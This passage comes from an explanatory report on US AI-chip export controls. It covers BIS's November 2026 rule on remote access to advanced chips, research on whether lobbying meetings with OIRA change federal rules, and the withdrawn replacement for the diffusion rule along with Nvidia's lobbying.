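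BIS narrowed that opening with a 132-page interim final rule, RIN 0694-AK50, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule regulates the chips and leaves much of BIS's earlier position on cloud services in place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is in one of those places.

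"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 750 advanced chips using the same conversion as for the diffusion rule. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites if those sites are networked to run as one. The requirement also applies when a data center changes its use of chips it already has. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

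The differences from the IaaS rule are considerable:

| | IaaS rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed in January 2024 | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Who must comply | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips |
| Customers covered | Foreign customers from any country | Companies based in, or ultimately owned from, Macau or arms-embargoed countries |
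| Threshold | None for identity checks | More than 12 million TPP |
| Main duty | Verify identity and keep records | Obtain a license |
| Main purpose | Deter and trace cyberattacks | Stop companies from renting chips they cannot import |

In practice, data centers will need to identify their customers under the new rule too. BIS wrote that they must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). One of ITIF's objections to the earlier proposal, that a Chinese company could hide its ownership behind a shell company, also applies to this rule.

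The new rule also appears to leave a gap that the IaaS rule would cover. The new rule applies to exports and later transfers abroad, so it probably would not cover a Chinese company renting chips in a data center in the United States.

In the same document, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them, which gives US cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories make on some chip designers. It formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce them.

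### OIRA's part and the first responses

Whether OIRA reviewed the November rule is unconfirmed. BIS would ordinarily have had to submit it, because the rule was the first attempt to license chips according to who rents them and so surely raised "novel legal or policy issues". But OIRA's administrator can waive review, and BIS did not mention OIRA when it announced the rule.

Any review of the rule had to fit into a short period. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group in the administration was working on the rule in August 2026. Its *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two unnamed people who said the department was still finalizing the rule on November 12. BIS announced it three days later, again without asking for comments first.

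OIRA may not have been the most useful office to lobby. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A company that knew this would have taken its case to those two offices, and OIRA's log does not cover conversations with either.

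No cloud or chip company's response to the rule is confirmed, but Morrison Foerster's advice to the industry suggests what companies may contest. The firm identified the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as subjects for comment. It also called BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data center deals "significant but contestable". That dispute could matter a great deal to operators that rented chips to Chinese companies because they understood the old opinions to allow it.

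John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, quickly supported the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said that China had exploited the loophole for years. The blog Bureaucracy Times was more skeptical. Its *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticized BIS for publishing no country-by-country evidence of diversion and asked whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have achieved as much as new licenses. Companies and governments in the five countries can raise both points with BIS in written comments until January 19, 2027.

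## Do the meetings change rules?

No 12866 meeting is confirmed to have changed a rule on AI chips or cloud computing. The research on whether meetings change rules covers rules from across the government, mostly ones that OIRA reviewed between 2001 and 2011. The larger studies found more change in rules that outsiders had lobbied OIRA about, but it is disputed whether the meetings caused it.

### Critics and defenders

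The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger health, safety and environmental rules, made the critics' case in its 2011 report "Behind Closed Doors at the White House". Rena Steinzor, the center's president, who co-wrote the report, summarized it in The Regulatory Review's *Centralized Review Politicizes Protection of Public Health, Worker Safety, and the Environment* (2011). She argued that agencies have the expertise and the legal duty to weigh public comments, and that OIRA then repeats the work with few experts and many industry lobbyists. In *OIRA's All-You-Can-Meet Policy in Practice*, the center proposed that OIRA stop meeting outsiders during a review and rely on agency staff and the written comments.

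Cass Sunstein ran OIRA from September 2009 to August 2012, so the center was partly criticizing his record. Sunstein (2013), in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, replied that critics greatly exaggerate the role of meetings. When a rule changes during review, he wrote, the usual reason is a comment from another agency or from the public. He could not recall a meeting that offered entirely new information, though he noted that staff ran most meetings without him. In his view, even if OIRA held 200 meetings, all with industry, and the rule then changed exactly as industry wished, the meetings might have had no effect.

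Sunstein acknowledged a theoretical risk of "epistemic capture", in which neutral officials who hear mostly from one side gradually come to share its view. He also thought some meetings were useful, especially when visitors pointed out a specific problem and proposed a fix. A meeting could draw officials' attention to a point even if it was already in the public comments.

He knew the process well, but his distinction between meetings and comments from other agencies is not entirely clear, because by his own account other White House offices often attend the meetings. A company could persuade an official from one of those offices, who might then raise the same point as an internal comment.

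The two sides also disagreed about access. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA desk officer, wrote in The Regulatory Review's *CPR Report on OIRA’s Meetings Ignores Their Context* (2011) that nobody could name a public interest group that OIRA had turned away. He had heard Sally Katzen, a former administrator, describe begging such groups to request meetings. The center blamed the groups' low participation on a lack of resources, but Shapiro answered that a group with enough money to file comments or go to court could afford a meeting. Meetings are now 30-minute calls, which strengthens his argument.

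### What the studies found

In *New Report*, the Center for Progressive Reform analyzed OIRA's online records from October 2001 to June 2011. In that time OIRA completed 6,194 reviews and held 1,080 meetings with outsiders. The center found that 65% of the participants represented industry and 12% represented public interest groups. In 73% of the reviews that involved meetings, OIRA met only with industry.

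The center also found that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change than rules without them. It said OIRA's changes consistently weakened rules, but complained that OIRA did not disclose what it had changed. The 29% figure therefore doesn't show how large the changes were or whether they favored industry.

Earlier researchers had been more cautious. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) summarizes three of their studies. Steven Croley (2003) examined lobbying in the 1990s using cross-tabulations and correlations. He found that most of the rules people lobbied on changed during review, but did not conclude that the lobbying was responsible. Balla, Deets and Maltzman (2011) found little evidence that lobbying generally changed rules. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, looked at 11 rules in 2003 and found that for seven of them, at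 least some of OIRA's recommendations resembled what outsiders had asked for, but it did not conclude that the outsiders had caused those recommendations.

Croley and Balla's team both relied on the government's own record of whether a rule had changed, which does not distinguish a corrected comma from a rewritten requirement. Haeder and Yackee instead measured how much the text changed. Of the 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, outsiders had lobbied on only 126, or about 8%. For the 119 lobbied rules with complete data, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft that the agency sent to OIRA with the published rule. On average, 18% of the text differed, but the median was 11% and the most heavily revised rule differed by 86%.

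They then used a two-stage statistical model, first estimating which rules were likely to attract lobbying. In the second stage, they estimated how much more the text changed with more lobbying, accounting for the first stage's results and factors such as the rule's length, its economic significance and how often OIRA had reviewed it before.

| Additional lobbying | Estimated extra change in the text (percentage points) | Statistically significant |
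|---|---|---|
| One more interest group | 0.6 | Yes |
| One more lobbying firm | 1.9 | Yes |
| One more meeting with only industry groups | 2.3 | Yes |
| One more meeting with only public interest groups | 5.0 | No |

By these estimates, lobbying by 20 groups would be associated with about 12 percentage points more change in a rule. Haeder and Yackee concluded that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

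The estimated effect of meetings with public interest groups is larger than the estimate for industry meetings, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Haeder and Yackee noted in *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) that public interest groups had lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. That is too few to show that OIRA pays less attention to them than to business. The evidence that they attend far fewer meetings is much stronger.

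Haeder and Yackee also read the changes and rated their importance, which did not alter the results. They left it to later researchers to find out whether the changes made rules stricter or looser.

Two examples show what influence might look like. Drug companies and related groups lobbied OIRA on a Food and Drug Administration rule about inhalers that use ozone-depleting substances. One document they submitted began by asking for a delay for a common asthma drug, and the published rule gave that drug an extra year. In the other case, a union of administrative law judges lobbied on a Social Security Administration rule that would have given the agency control over scheduling the judges' hearings. The published rule made the scheduling program a three-year pilot and dropped a minimum annual caseload. The union brought no documents to its meeting, but its members had already objected in public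 comments, so OIRA did not need the meeting to learn of their concerns.

In *Influenced or Influencer?*, Cattaneo (2022) reviewed the research and found little evidence that outsiders improperly influence OIRA, and at least as much evidence that meetings improve rulemaking. This doesn't rule out proper influence, such as OIRA accepting a company's good argument and asking the agency to change its rule.

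### Why the link may not be causal

People request meetings about rules they expect to be costly to them. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* describes groups going to OIRA when they think a rule will hurt them and the agency is unlikely to respond without more pressure. Costly rules also receive closer scrutiny from OIRA and other agencies, as Shapiro pointed out, so they would probably change more than other rules even without a meeting.

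A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose meetings have no effect, and OIRA reviews 200 rules, half costly and half routine. Other agencies' objections lead to changes in 80 of the costly rules and 40 of the routine ones. If companies hold meetings on 60 of the costly rules and 10 of the routine ones, chosen at random within each group, about 74% of the rules with meetings will change, compared with 52% of the others. Rules with meetings would be about 40% more likely to change, a wider gap than the Center for Progressive Reform found.

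Haeder and Yackee's statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. They had no measure of how strongly other agencies objected to a draft, which Sunstein considered a main reason rules change. They also recognized that groups may lobby mainly when they expect to win. Companies that meet with OIRA often lobby elsewhere at the same time, so a logged meeting may be only one part of a larger campaign. Haeder and Yackee described their result as an association that "may or may not be causal".

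The studies also apply imperfectly to chip rules. Haeder and Yackee examined final rules, which had usually been through public comment, and Sunstein's view that meetings rarely add anything new depends partly on those comments. BIS issued its main chip controls without taking comments first, so OIRA could learn more from a meeting, although the visitors would know less about the draft.

Sunstein mentioned that OIRA might also affect such rules by urging an agency to seek public comments instead of issuing an interim final rule. The trade associations would have liked OIRA to do this for the AI diffusion rule. If OIRA did, it failed to persuade BIS.

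### The replacement for the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule went ahead despite industry's objections, but its first proposed replacement did not go ahead. On February 26, 2026, OIRA announced that BIS had submitted a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had said in the Unified Agenda it intended to repeal parts of the diffusion rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for the secure use of US AI technology abroad.

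Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* describes a 129-page draft that the Commerce Department had just sent to OMB, almost certainly the same rule. It was BIS's sixth version, and it would have required foreign buyers of AI chips to get US government licenses. Industry did not find the draft streamlined, and one industry source called it "diffusion 2.0".

The administration was divided too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had presumably signed the draft, since a draft needs his signature before it can leave the department. But a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls, or his policy of encouraging exports of American AI. Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", although it was the sixth version and BIS had submitted it as a final rule. The Commerce Department said publicly that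 officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had used in agreements with Middle Eastern countries.

OMB had until the following Thursday, apparently March 12, to return the results of other agencies' review. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13, 15 days after submitting it. Chemical Facility Security News could not explain the withdrawal and expected BIS to submit a revised version soon. No 12866 meeting on the draft is confirmed, though companies had time to request one and had some idea from press reports of what to object to.

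Industry groups opposed the diffusion rule, and at least some in industry opposed the replacement. The most obvious difference was that Biden's officials wanted the diffusion rule, while Trump's White House disliked the replacement. This fits Haeder and Yackee's view of OMB officials as the president's representatives, and Sunstein's account, in which OIRA cannot ignore an objection from a senior presidential adviser.

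Neither outcome shows what a meeting with OIRA would have achieved. Companies could have won a concession on the diffusion rule, such as the extra time to comply, by meeting OIRA, without stopping the rule. Meetings about the replacement could have made no difference, because the White House already opposed it. A better test would compare two similar drafts that faced the same objections inside the government, where only one had meetings.

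### Lobbying outside the log

White House officials may have formed their view of the replacement partly by listening to companies, in conversations that need not have involved OIRA. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump on December 3, 2025 to discuss export controls, according to a source cited in *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (Mason, Nellis and Sophia, Reuters, 2025). In a podcast released that day, Huang said administration officials were "always available" when he called with a concern. OIRA logs only conversations with its own staff, so it would have no reason to record such conversations.

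The administration announced in 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which the company had lobbied hard for. Axios reporters Caputo and Curi wrote in *Scoop* (2026) that Huang had largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips to China was good for national security. He argued that the sales would keep China dependent on US technology and discourage it from developing its own.

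BIS carried out the policy in a final rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, it had presumed that it would deny licenses for such chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Exporters must meet several conditions:

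- The chips sent to China and Macau may have no more than half the total TPP of the same chips sent to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or divert manufacturing capacity from them.
- An independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.

According to its text, the rule was a significant regulatory action under section 3(f) of Executive Order 12866. Such rules ordinarily go to OIRA, but BIS did not mention a review or any meetings when it published this one, so neither is confirmed. BIS took no public comments beforehand, relying on the exemption for export controls.

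Trump had already decided to allow the sales, so a meeting at OIRA could probably have affected only the conditions. Huang's access to the president may have helped Nvidia regain a market, but the company's earlier lobbying suggests it disliked at least one of the conditions. Nvidia had opposed a bill that would have made it offer chips to US customers before it could get a license to sell them to "countries of concern", and BIS's condition about US orders has a similar purpose.

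Companies without that kind of access had fewer options in 2025. Exporters could once question officials at public sessions of BIS's technical advisory committees. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reports that BIS cut those sessions from hours to less than a minute, with everyone's line muted. One session in September lasted 36 seconds. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told staff in March to limit their conversations with companies. A call with OIRA may therefore have become more valuable to a small exporter, because it could still get one.

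In November 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick was reportedly the obstacle to new chip controls. According to Caputo and Curi, who cited six high-level sources, Trump had approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China three times that year, in May, in August and on November 5, and each time Lutnick and Kessler resisted carrying it out.

On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Security Adviser Marco Rubio and other officials pressed Lutnick to act, and they took the dispute to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China, but Trump told the group to go ahead. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back", and nothing had happened when the story appeared on November 11. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted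 Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

Caputo and Curi did not report that Nvidia had asked Lutnick to delay, and such a request would not appear in OIRA's log. BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips ten days after the Oval Office meeting, but it is unclear whether that rule was the action Trump had approved.
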